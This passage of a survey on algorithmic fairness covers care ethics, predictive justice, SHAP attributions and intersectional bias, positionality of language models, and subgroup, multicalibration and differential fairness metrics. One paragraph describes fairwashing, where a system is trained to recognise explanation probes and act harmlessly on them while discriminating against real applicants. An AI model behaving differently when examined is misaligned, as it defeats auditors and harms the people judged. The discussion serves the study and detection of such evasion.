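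The two approaches share Young's suspicion of formulas but differ from her on institutions. Young and Green want rules that apply to strangers and that a court or a voter can enforce. Care ethicists expect good conduct to come from attention to particular people, and Birhane explicitly presents her work as reflection rather than a set of solutions. Care ethics is therefore more useful than such rules for noticing that an applicant needs a car to get to work, but less useful for deciding between 2,000 applicants whom the bank will never meet. The political theorist Joan Tronto, a major contributor to care ethics, warned that carers tend to favour those close to them and to decide for other people what they need. A welfare agency that collects data on poor families to help them faces both dangers.

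Gray and Witt are also more hopeful than Hampton about the people who build these systems. Their advice assumes that a project should go ahead if practitioners are careful enough, while Hampton thinks some projects, such as predictive policing, should not exist.

### What formal work can contribute

Some computer scientists agree that society needs deep reform but still defend their methods. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues describe four ways technical work can help people who want such reform. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it. It can force an institution to state its aims precisely, which gives opponents something definite to contest. It can rebut exaggerated claims about what technology can do. It can also draw attention to an old injustice, because people may notice it in a story about an algorithm after overlooking it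 when the decisions were made on paper.

Rebutting technical claims about software has had practical results. In 2017, US immigration authorities wanted software that would predict which visitors would commit crimes or contribute to society. A group of 54 experts, many of them computer scientists, wrote that no computational method could assess these traits reliably, and the authorities dropped the plan in 2018. The experts' technical standing made their objection harder to dismiss than a philosopher's argument that the software was unjust would have been.

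Defenders of formal work and their critics disagree less here than the tone of the debate suggests. Green himself mentions statistical studies that helped campaigners challenge the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. But the same calculation can serve as evidence for a campaign or as a certificate for a company like Pymetrics. Abebe and colleagues show that formal work can support reform, which refutes the claim that it can only distract from it. Finding out how often each use occurs would require studying organisations.

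A different defence holds that accurate prediction matters morally in its own right. In a 2021 thought experiment by the philosopher Brian Hedden, people in two rooms each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in Room A have coins that land heads 75% of the time, and 20 have coins that do so 25% of the time. In Room B the numbers are reversed. A predictor reads each coin and forecasts heads for the 75% coins and tails for the rest. No predictor could do better, and this one ignores the rooms. Yet on average it wrongly forecasts heads for 57% of the people in Room A whose coins land tails, and for only 8% of those in Room B.

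Hedden concluded that most of the statistical criteria, including equal error rates, are not necessary for fairness. Lin and Chen welcome this result because Hedden adds that the unfairness may lie in background social conditions or in how people use a prediction. If he is right, a prediction can be fair without satisfying the metrics, and satisfying them is not enough for justice. A critic can reply that nobody arranged the coins in Hedden's example, whereas a history of exclusion helped determine who is a poor credit risk.

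Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend a duty that takes that history into account. In their 2023 theory of predictive justice, a model can wrong a disadvantaged group by performing worse for it, apart from any harm that follows. As Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) summarise the theory in *Evidence Without Injustice*, a model is just only if its makers could not improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones. The worse the background injustice, the more a gap in performance matters. Developers can meet this duty without waiting for housing reform. Meeting it would not help the wrongly refused people in Group 2, because the bank's model already works as well for that group as for Group 1.

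### Crime cameras and predictive policing

Almost all data about people come from an unjust society, so a principle against every use of such data would rule out nearly every decision. Loi and colleagues try to say which uses are unfair by comparing two imaginary systems for sending out police patrols. The predictive system forecasts crime from historical records. The camera system waits until someone reports a violent crime, then scans footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send officers mostly to the same minority neighbourhoods, whose innocent residents bear most of the mistaken stops. Loi and colleagues nevertheless expect most people to find the predictive system less fair than the camera system.

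They argue that existing theories do not explain why sending patrols to areas on the basis of forecasts seems worse than doing so on the basis of camera footage. An engineer could adjust the two systems until their error rates matched, and the forecasts would still seem worse. Race influences the output of both, because segregation and disinvestment helped to concentrate crime in these areas. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that acting on evidence of a past injustice can compound it, but sending patrols on the basis of camera footage does that too. The theory of predictive justice does not distinguish them either, since both systems operate in the same society.

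Under their own test, evidence passes if it would still be informative after any injustice was removed from the mechanism that makes it informative. Camera footage of an assault passes, because a camera would still record the assault in a city that had never been segregated. Records of where past crimes occurred mostly fail, because crime in such a city would not cluster in the same way. Historical data about a busy railway station are an exception and pass, because crowds would attract pickpockets in any society.

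The implications of failing it depend on how an institution uses the evidence. Loi and colleagues urge caution about punitive uses, such as extra patrols. For supportive uses, such as street lighting or community mediation, they think failure strengthens the case for acting, because the help goes to people whom injustice has put at risk.

They argue that if a drug works less well in people with type 2 diabetes, a hospital may take the disease into account when the drug is scarce, even if poverty contributed to the disease, because the biology would be the same in a just world. But if the drug fails because poor patients cannot get to appointments, they argue that the hospital should provide transport rather than withhold the drug.

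The test depends on judgements about a world nobody can observe. Loi and colleagues reply that people make counterfactual judgements all the time and need only reasonable confidence in them. Their reply is plausible for cameras but less so for a defendant's previous convictions, which may reflect discriminatory policing, a lasting disposition, or both. The argument also starts from the intuition that the two systems differ in fairness, and a reader who finds them equally unfair has little reason to accept the principle meant to explain the difference.

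Loi and colleagues also apply the test to credit. American ZIP codes fail it because they predict repayment largely as a result of segregation, which separated people by race and wealth. Income would probably pass, since people with little money would struggle to repay a large loan in any society. The bank in the earlier example could therefore make its model's evidence acceptable by replacing ZIP codes with income. If it kept refusing the same people, those in Group 2 would still lose $3,000 each.

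## Philosophical arguments about knowledge and transparency

People who are refused a bank loan will want to know why. The bank may be unable to tell them, since its model may combine hundreds of features in ways that no employee can follow. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for describing how such models reach their outputs. Many of these methods use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output. Feminist critics ask what these descriptions leave out and whether the people who receive them can use them.

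### How Shapley values divide responsibility

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how partners could divide the proceeds of a joint venture when each partner's contribution depends on who else has joined. Each partner receives the average amount by which their arrival raises the proceeds, taken over every order in which the partners could join. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in a method called SHAP, which treats features as the partners and the model's score as the proceeds.

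Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the model's average output for someone about whom one knows only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The first bracket is the proportion of random orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, and the second is the change in the output when j is added to S. Twenty features form more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

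Much of the method's appeal comes from a proof that no other formula satisfies the same four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that always contribute equally. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes the output gets a share of zero. Additivity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

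### A model that rejects only Black women

Suppose an employer's model gives a score of 1, meaning an interview, to every applicant except Black women, who get 0. A Black woman asks why she was rejected, and the employer compares her with a white man. An analyst can change his features into hers in two orders. If race changes first, the score stays at 1, because the model accepts Black men, and it falls to 0 when gender changes. If gender changes first, the score falls only when race changes. Each feature accounts for the whole fall in one order and none of it in the other, so the average is −0.5 for each.

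In this model, neither being Black nor being a woman alone lowers an applicant's score, but the applicant would naturally conclude that she lost half a point for each. The table compares this model with two others that treat Black men and white women very differently.

| | Rejects only Black women | Takes off half a point for each | Accepts only white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a white man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
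| Score of a Black man | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score of a white woman | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score of a Black woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her Shapley value for race | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Her Shapley value for gender | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Interaction of race and gender | −1 | 0 | +1 |

All three models yield the same Shapley values for the Black woman, −1/2 for race and −1/2 for gender. This result follows from the axioms, so better software would not change it. Efficiency requires the values to sum to −1, and symmetry requires them to be equal because race and gender are interchangeable in each model. Any method that gives each feature a single number and satisfies these two axioms will produce the same values.

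The attribution also depends on the comparison. Comparing the same woman with a Black man attributes the whole difference to her gender, while comparing her with a white woman attributes it to her race. Developers usually compare each person with the average of a sample. If the sample had equal numbers of all four groups, race and gender would each have a share of −0.375, which would still not show the effect of their combination. The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* made a similar mistake by looking for discrimination by race or by sex but never by both together.

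Game theorists had a remedy by 1999, and Lundberg and two colleagues built a version of it into SHAP in 2018. For two features, the interaction value is

v({race, gender}) − v({race}) − v({gender}) + v(∅)

This is the effect of changing both features minus the effects of changing each alone. For the model that rejects only Black women, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The software can then correctly report 0 for race alone, 0 for gender alone and −1 for the pair. For the model that accepts only white men, the value is +1, because changing either race or gender alone lowers the score from 1 to 0, and changing both can't lower it further.

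So the problem has a technical solution if an auditor examines pairs of features. But pairwise values would in turn split up a rule that depended on three features, and a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The auditor therefore needs some reason to examine certain combinations first.

### What attribution methods assume about knowledge

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, argue that design choices in such methods express values about what counts as knowledge, although designers present them as technical virtues. Designers call an axiom "desirable" without saying for whom or for what purpose. Game theorists were more guarded about Shapley's axioms, some of which a 1957 textbook called "not so innocent". User studies also suggest that no method is best for everything. In one, SHAP did little to help data scientists spot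 obvious problems in their data, while in another its explanations matched human intuition well.

Hancox-Li and Kumar particularly criticize the requirement that shares add up. It suits a linear model, where each feature has a separate effect. They argue that where features interact strongly, it gives only the appearance of understanding, and the even split in the Black applicant's case supports their argument. They accept that a simplification may be right for some purposes. They also acknowledge a good reason to start from axioms. When an explanation looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault, and a proof at least guarantees that the method has some property, even if it is not the one a user needs.

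Another assumption is about what an explanation describes. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone from the north of a city and nobody from the south, and does not use race. The city has equal numbers of Black and white residents, with 80% of white residents in the north and 80% of Black residents in the south. A Black applicant from the south scores 0, against an average of 0.5. Interventional SHAP disregards correlations between features, so it assigns the whole difference of −0.5 to the address and nothing to race. Observational SHAP takes correlations into account. It assigns −0.35 to the address and −0.15 to race, because knowing only that an applicant is Black lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.2.

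SHAP's developers describe the interventional version as "true to the model" and the observational one as "true to the data", and they recommend the former for most uses. They tested both on loan applications by measuring how far an applicant could lower the predicted risk by moving one feature to its average. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that real applicants can rarely change one thing at a time. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job also resets their years of service to zero. The two versions have different uses, though, and both are reasonable. The interventional version helps an engineer repairing the lender's model, who needs to know that it uses addresses. But it would not show that using addresses brings segregation into lending, which a campaigner needs to know.

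Hancox-Li and Kumar trace this focus on the model rather than the world partly to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 proposed measuring a variable's importance by how much worse a model predicts without it. Earlier statisticians had mostly used importance to choose variables for a simpler and truer description of reality. Breiman cared about accurate prediction, which Hancox-Li and Kumar link to his work on government contracts. This history makes it harder to regard his measure as the only natural one, though it does not show that he was wrong.

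Critics also object to how SHAP, a tool for explaining a model's predictions, is packaged as software. Programmers value modules that work anywhere and hide their details, and SHAP lets a data scientist produce a chart with little idea of how the tool works. In one study, many data scientists trusted the charts but could not describe what they showed.

Hancox-Li and Kumar propose that marginalised people help design explanations of systems that allocate housing or health care to them. They also want researchers to test explanation methods on people with a real task, whereas most studies ask online workers to judge explanations of predictions that serve no stated purpose. Charts could remind viewers that features shown as separate bars interact, show correlated features as less certain, or put several explanations side by side. Hancox-Li and Kumar would keep formal methods but state what each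 one leaves out.

They go further and suggest making some charts deliberately ambiguous, so that viewers have to interpret them. This would suit a data scientist who trusts charts too readily, but someone refused a loan needs a definite reason to contest, and a bank could use ambiguity as an excuse for never giving one.

### What an auditor has to know

In *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) generated 120 job applications with five features: teamwork, experience, willingness to work nights, gender and race. They then trained a neural network on hiring decisions that were strongly biased against Black women. The network rejected all 10 Black women in the pool, who were on average as well qualified as the other applicants, while the average rejection rate was 72%. Yet when the researchers averaged the SHAP values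 over all applicants, night work and experience appeared to be the main influences, and race and gender looked minor. A technical team could easily have dismissed the values for race and gender as noise, because they were also small for a network trained on unbiased decisions.

Much of the problem comes from averaging. In the simpler example above, with a white man as the comparison, race has a value of −0.5 for each Black woman and 0 for everyone else. If 10 of 120 applicants are Black women, the average size is about 0.04. Huang and colleagues also argue that SHAP systematically understates intersectional bias, but this is less convincing as a general claim. In the simpler example, the values for race and gender together account for the woman's entire loss, but they don't show that the loss depends on her being both Black and a woman.

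Huang and colleagues use the case to illustrate a broader argument against "technical XAI", their name for the view that specialists can detect and interpret bias largely on their own. Detecting a particular bias, like recognising a king, requires knowledge of society, whereas anyone can recognise a triangle by counting its sides. The same mathematical function may represent the effect of gender in one system and of experience in another, and a ZIP code can stand in for race only where neighbourhoods are racially segregated. They argue that specialists will often lack the necessary social knowledge, partly because the people who have suffered from a bias are seldom heard. They conclude that technical XAI is unreliable, and propose an "integrated XAI" in which people from many backgrounds help to choose and design the methods.

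The argument is weakest where it infers from the need for this knowledge that marginalised people need to take part. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, someone tells the technical team about the history of intersectionality. The team then averages the SHAP values within each subgroup and finds that race and gender matter far more for Black women. No Black woman takes part in this discovery, and the specialists could have read about that history instead. Huang and colleagues concede that some specialists have the relevant knowledge or come from marginalised groups themselves, and they limit their claim to what is usually the case. Their case for participation would be stronger for a bias that nobody has yet described in print.

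They add that confirming the bias conclusively would require a new method that can change two features together. Interaction values already come close to this. An analyst with access to the model could also change race and gender together in a copy of each application and see whether the decision changes. That test would be far more convincing than the rejection figures, because at a rejection rate of 72%, all ten of ten applicants would be rejected by chance about 4% of the time.

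### From explainability to response-ability

An organisation can also supply a misleading explanation deliberately. SHAP probes a model with artificial variations on real cases. A dishonest lender can train a system to recognise these variations and apply a harmless rule to them, while discriminating against actual applicants. Researchers call such deception fairwashing. After reviewing work on it, Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no method that explains a finished model from its inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. An explanation that suggests unfairness is still evidence of a problem.

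They also describe unfairness that only an explanation would reveal. Two borrowers differ only in their group, and the model approves both. But it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Borrowers who use the model as a guide will learn different lessons about how to get a loan, depending on their group.

In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) judge an explanation by whether it enables people to evaluate an AI system critically and respond to it, a capacity they call "response-ability". To respond, a borrower who learns that her income counted most against her may also need to know how the bank sets its threshold, who hears appeals, and whether other people in her position get the same treatment. They therefore want designers to explain a system's purpose and setting as well as its model, and to ask who benefits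 from the explanation and what it leaves unexplained. They also call for forms of explanation that do not rely solely on Western ideas of rational argument, but they give no example.

Their paper is a sketch, and they leave open whether anyone can turn it into a method or whether a profit-making company would adopt it. Because of their view of knowledge, they would rather work on particular cases than produce something that applies everywhere. This is a problem for a regulator, who has to hold every bank to the same standard.

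### Faults in the system and faults in society

Someone who receives an explanation also has to work out whom to hold responsible. Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, distinguishes three situations that people commonly call bias. Technical bias is a systematic gap between the data and reality with a purely technical cause. Socio-technical bias is a gap that results from structural inequality. In societal bias, the data correctly depict an unequal society, so there is no gap.

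Lopez illustrates three kinds of bias with an algorithm that Austria's employment service designed to predict job seekers' prospects. Using records from before the Covid pandemic to predict outcomes after it is technical bias. Recording only two genders, when Austrian law recognises others, is socio-technical bias. Predicting that women will find work less often, when employers do hire them less often, is societal bias. Such a prediction does harm if officials use it to withhold support, but Lopez points out that it can also reveal the inequality and give people grounds for political action.

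Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, turn this classification into a procedure for reading explanations. Two of them had already warned, in *Careful Explanations*, that parts of explainable AI can conflict with feminist values despite its aim of detecting discrimination. The reader first asks whether the explanation shows that the system relied on an identity category, such as gender, or on a proxy for one. If so, the reader asks whether that use deviates from reality. A deviation that results from structural inequality is socio-technical bias, which the provider can repair and a court may be able to punish. If there is no deviation but the reality is unjust, the bias is societal and the remedy is political. Fahimi and colleagues match socio-technical bias to Fraser's concept of recognition and societal bias to her concept of redistribution.

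Fahimi and colleagues apply this to two invented cases, both using SHAP. In the first, a technology company tells a rejected applicant that three facts counted most: she has less than three years' experience in the industry, she attended an all-female college, and she cannot program in Java. The college is an obvious proxy for gender. They classify the bias as socio-technical because the law forbids employers to discriminate by gender. The company could rebalance its training data, for instance by adding synthetic CVs from women. The applicant could use the explanation in court to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the company would then have to rebut.

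In the second case, a bank tells a woman that it refused her a loan mainly because of the age of her oldest account, her four credit cards and her lack of a property loan. The explanation doesn't mention gender, and only a reader who knows that women have owned less property than men would recognise the last item as a proxy for it. Fahimi and colleagues call this societal bias, because property does indicate wealth and lenders may lawfully consider it. Their remedy is to change who owns property.

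"Reality" means what the law requires in the hiring case and what the statistics show in the credit case. By the statistical standard, the hiring model's bias would be societal, because the model was accurate about an industry that mostly employs men. Fahimi and colleagues admit this, and say that a diagnosis reflects a commitment to one version of reality. In practice, whether a bias is blamed on the company or on society depends largely on whether the law forbids it. The legal line is less clear than the credit case suggests, because European law also restricts apparently neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies them can justify them.

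Diagnosing the bias as societal could place too little responsibility on the bank. Redistributing property would take decades, while the bank could soften the effects of a refusal this year. Fahimi and colleagues do say, however, that people may also demand action from the institution, including that it stop using the system.

They also acknowledge that few companies provide explanations of this kind, although the European Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people assessed for credit by a fully automated system must receive meaningful information about its logic. A person who gets an explanation needs legal knowledge, time and money to use it, so they suggest passing explanations to civil society organisations, which can pool them. Pooling may also reveal patterns that a single refusal rarely shows, though they do not stress this advantage. SHAP also cannot show how a system encodes gender.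 For that they recommend counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have altered the decision. If "male" is the only alternative to "female" that ever appears, the system has two gender categories. Both of their cases consider gender alone, so neither addresses combinations of characteristics, which SHAP handles worst.

### Where a language model's answers come from

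In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "bias" fits large language models poorly. Bias means deviation from a standard, so every use of the word implies one. A court can compare a hiring model's decisions with a legal standard, but no law defines the right answer when someone asks a language model to explain a strike or write a story. Researchers often leave the standard unstated. A review the paper cites found no working definition of bias in 82% of 189 papers on the subject.

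Murray-Rust and colleagues use the example of a website that requires users to give their real names. An engineer could check whether its software wrongly flags names from some ethnic groups more often than others. That check would not settle what a real name is, who should decide, or whether the site needs the rule at all. The company has taken a position on these questions, and Murray-Rust and colleagues want critics to argue with it directly.

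They therefore propose to study a language model's positionality, a term that social researchers use for the standpoint from which someone makes a claim. They describe it as building up in layers, starting with the texts that people happened to write. Developers select a corpus from these texts and train a model on it, then adjust the model using the judgements of paid raters and written statements of how it should behave. A company that deploys the model adds an interface and hidden instructions called a system prompt. Finally, the user's words shape the answer. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context accounted for about 90% of the variation in answers to a political questionnaire.

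At each layer they distinguish the makers' position, the behaviour the makers intended, and the behaviour that resulted. The makers of C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models, meant to filter out harmful material, but their filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. A model trained on the filtered text can end up with less information about both groups even if nobody involved held a view about either. Disclosure is also uneven. Researchers have recorded a good deal about the raters, who have little power, while companies mostly describe themselves through general statements of values.

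Murray-Rust and colleagues ask about the positionality of language models in order to reduce the excessive trust people place in them. This is their reply to a possible objection that feminists developed the concept to win a hearing for marginalised people, and that it is odd to apply it to a corporate product. They argue that people have often believed Black women too little and believe language models too much. They also deny that a model is a person or an accountable speaker. Their argument requires only that people read a model's text as though somebody had said it.

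### Even-handedness and the view from everywhere

Developers generally say that they want their models to be even-handed. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published work on measuring political bias in 2025, and treat the aim as a claim to speak from no particular standpoint. This is unfair to the modest version of the aim, because a teacher can present both sides of a dispute with equal care without pretending to have no opinions. Developers can test whether a model does the same by requesting an essay on each side and comparing the two. But someone has to choose the disputes and decide which views count as the sides, so a model can be even-handed only between particular alternatives. A test built around the two main American parties, for example, would be little help in judging fairness between landowners and tenants in Kenya.

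Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes that a language model might approach impartiality by accumulating identities, which would give it a "view from everywhere". John Rawls had instead set identities aside, asking people to imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Nobody can really forget these things, and feminist critics warned that people who try may treat the dominant group's circumstances as normal. A language model has no class or childhood to forget, and its training text contains arguments from both rich and poor people.

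Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists several ways it could be false. A model might merely average the opinions in its corpus, or repeat the cautious language its developers rewarded. A single moderate answer can hide that people fall into opposed camps. One test is whether a model's judgements stay the same when the identities in a dilemma change but everyone's material circumstances do not. A model could pass this test even if its answers reflect a recognisable outlook, such as cosmopolitan liberalism, which Neuman warns against calling unbiased.

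Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that any such "everywhere" has passed through a particular corpus, pool of raters and set of company rules, so it is still a view from somewhere, with its origins obscured. Neuman's point about Rawls supports them. The economist John Harsanyi showed that a person who maximises expected utility and has an equal chance of becoming anyone will choose utilitarian principles, whereas Rawls thought that people in the same situation would give priority to the worst off. Knowing every standpoint does not settle how to weigh them, and whatever rule a model's training produces for combining them is itself a position.

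### What a user could do with a disclosed position

Some scholars want developers to publish positionality statements for their models, as many social researchers do for their studies. Under a related proposal, reflexive annotation, the people who label training data would record how their own background influenced each label. Some projects already state their position openly. Te Hiku Media, for example, builds Māori language models under a licence that leaves the Māori community in charge of the data.

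Specific disclosures are more useful than general ones. Users can't do much with a warning that a model may reflect Western perspectives. If the developer disclosed that a filter had removed most African American English from the training data, a speaker of that dialect could expect misunderstandings, and a school could choose another product. Someone seeking a chatbot's advice about a dispute with a landlord could ask for the tenant's side or go elsewhere if they knew that the company offering the chatbot rents out property.

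Even a specific statement describes only what the developers intended, and Murray-Rust and colleagues report that models often fail to follow the principles written for them. A model's answers also change with the conversation, so a statement fixed at release cannot describe them all. A user who knows which way a model leans still does not know how far to correct for it. Companies might use disclosure to shift responsibility to users, telling anyone who was misled that the warning was there to read. Murray-Rust and colleagues did not test whether people rely on a model differently after reading about its position, and the data scientists' trust in charts they could not describe is a reason to doubt that they do.

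Journalists, regulators and large customers may benefit more from disclosure than individual users do. If a company states that its model represents tenants' and landlords' arguments equally well, an outsider can ask the model the same thousand questions from each side and publish any differences in its answers.

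## Mathematical results on overlapping groups

A model can pass separate fairness tests for sex and race while rejecting everyone with a particular combination of the two. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a training course, with equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The model accepts every white man and every Black woman, and rejects everyone else.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
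|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants accepted | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| White applicants accepted | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies statistical parity for each attribute, yet no Black man or white woman gets a place. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, used the same example with the outcomes reversed and named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

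Separate tests by sex and by race miss the problem because they provide too little information. Describing how the model treats the four groups takes four acceptance rates, but the tests provide only three independent numbers: the overall rate, the rate for men and the rate for Black applicants. The rates for women and for white applicants can be calculated from these. Ten two-valued attributes produce 1,024 combinations, but separate tests provide only 11 independent numbers.

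Testing pairs of attributes helps, but a model can pass those tests and still treat groups defined by three attributes unequally. Take three characteristics, such as being a woman, being Black and being disabled, and suppose that all eight combinations are equally common. A model that accepts people with an even number of these characteristics and rejects everyone else accepts half of every group defined by one or two of them. However, it accepts either everyone or no one in each group defined by all three.

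### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues proposed testing a large collection of groups at once. Their definition, subgroup fairness, requires that for every group g in the collection

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest violation the auditor will tolerate. Black men in the example are a quarter of the applicants, and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A parallel definition compares false positive rates.

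The collection cannot contain every possible group, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misjudges. Kearns and colleagues admit only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. They measure the simplicity of the available rules by their VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of records, violations in the data will be close to those in the wider population.

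They also proved that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially the same problem as predicting the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants. If a group suffers a violation of size γ, guesses based only on membership of that group can be right at least 50% + γ of the time. In the example, guessing that the model accepts Black women and nobody else is right for 75% of applicants. Conversely, if guesses based on protected attributes beat a coin toss, some group has a violation of at least half the margin. The guess about Black women beats a coin toss by 25 points, and the violation for that group is 0.125.

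On standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method solves every case of this prediction problem, even when a short list of attributes defines each group. But ordinary machine learning methods often solve such problems well in practice, and an auditor can use them too. To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs:

1. The Learner trains a model that makes as few mistakes as possible.
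2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest violation.
3. If the violation exceeds γ, the Learner trains a new model, with a penalty for treating that group differently.
4. The Auditor examines the average behaviour of all the models so far, and the two programs repeat the process until neither can do much better.

The method produces a set of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision. Identical applicants have the same chance of acceptance but may get different decisions. One version of the game provably comes close to the most accurate fair solution in a reasonable number of rounds, if both programs can solve their problems perfectly. Real programs can't, so the evidence for using the method comes from experiments.

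In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) ran the game on four datasets. One described 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict which had high rates of violent crime. With no fairness constraint, the model was wrong 12% of the time and its worst violation was 0.026. The game cut the violation to below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16%. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this reduces a gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

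They also tested whether equalising false positive rates on each attribute separately would produce subgroup fairness. It nearly did on the law school data, but on the other three datasets, models trained this way did much worse on subgroup fairness than models trained by the game. Popoola and Sheppard take such findings as a reason to add subgroup audits to the standard tests.

Several limitations make the experimental results less conclusive. The groups in the crime data are sets of communities with a similar racial make-up, not people with intersecting identities, and the researchers measured fairness on the same records they used for training. On census data, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. The Auditor can also miss a group, so the worst fairness violation may be larger than the one it finds.

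### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for a group and still be inaccurate for many of its members. Suppose 1,000 borrowers live in a poor neighbourhood. Of the 500 with steady work, 90% would repay a loan, compared with 30% of the others. If a bank gives every borrower a score of 60%, the scores are perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood. But if the bank lends only to people who score above 70%, it refuses all 1,000, including 450 people with steady work who would have repaid.

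Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, responded with multicalibration. It requires that for every group S in a chosen collection, and for every score v,

| P(Y = 1 | R = v, S) − v | ≤ α

where α is now the permitted gap between the score and the true rate. The groups may overlap, and they need not involve protected attributes at all. If the collection includes residents with steady work, the lender's uniform score fails.

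The training method starts with any set of scores and searches for a group whose members share a score that is wrong on average by more than α. It corrects their scores by the average error and searches again. In the example, it raises the scores of people with steady work to 90% and lowers the others to 30%. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process has to end.

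This also explains why multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy, whereas equalising error rates often makes predictions worse. The number of records the theorem requires grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as the groups shrink or the permitted gap narrows. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the required number by about 2.8, and halving the permitted gap multiplies it by about 45.

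Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend their preference for calibration with a weather-forecasting example that makes the same point as Hedden's coins. If it rains far more often in one city than in another, even the best possible forecasts will give a higher chance of rain on the first city's sunny days than on the second's, so they will fail tests that compare errors across groups.

The reply to the coin example also applies to this story, since nobody caused the difference in rainfall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data, and that a group's members may earn less because of historical discrimination. A multicalibrated model would predict the resulting defaults accurately. It protects people from a lender who has not bothered to tell them apart, but it does not remedy the injustice behind an accurate prediction.

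### Differential fairness

Subgroup fairness and multicalibration both give small groups weaker protection. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) objected that minorities are often the people who most need protection. In their example, a model accepts 80% of one group and 10% of another. The violation of subgroup fairness is 0.175 if the second group is half the population but 0.007 if it is 1%, although the model treats its members the same in both cases.

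They proposed comparing every pair of subgroups directly. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups s and t,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε

In other words, ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' rates of the same outcome. If a model accepts 60% of one subgroup and 30% of another, the acceptance ratio is 2 and the rejection ratio is 70% to 40%, or 1.75. The larger ratio counts, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. When all rates are equal, ε is 0. The 80% rule of thumb from American employment law corresponds to ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

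Including rejections makes the test stricter than the 80% rule. A model that accepts 99% of one subgroup and 90% of another passes that rule. But it rejects members of the second subgroup ten times as often, so ε is about 2.3.

Foulds and colleagues proved that if a model is ε-differentially fair for the full combinations of attributes, it is at least as fair for every broader group. For instance, the acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for the subgroups of women, so it lies within their range. With ten two-valued attributes, an auditor who checks the 1,024 full combinations covers all 59,048 groups that one or more of the attributes can define. The table illustrates the theorem with an invented university, using figures from a medical study.

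| Share admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 88% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 72% |
| Both races | 78% | 83% | |

Within each race, the university admits applicants of gender A at a higher rate, but overall it admits a higher share of gender B, because most applicants of gender A belong to the race with the lower admission rate. The value of ε is 0.23 for gender alone, 0.87 for race alone and 1.51 for the combinations. The last figure comes from the rejection rates, which are 31% for applicants of gender B and race 2 and 7% for those of gender A and race 1.

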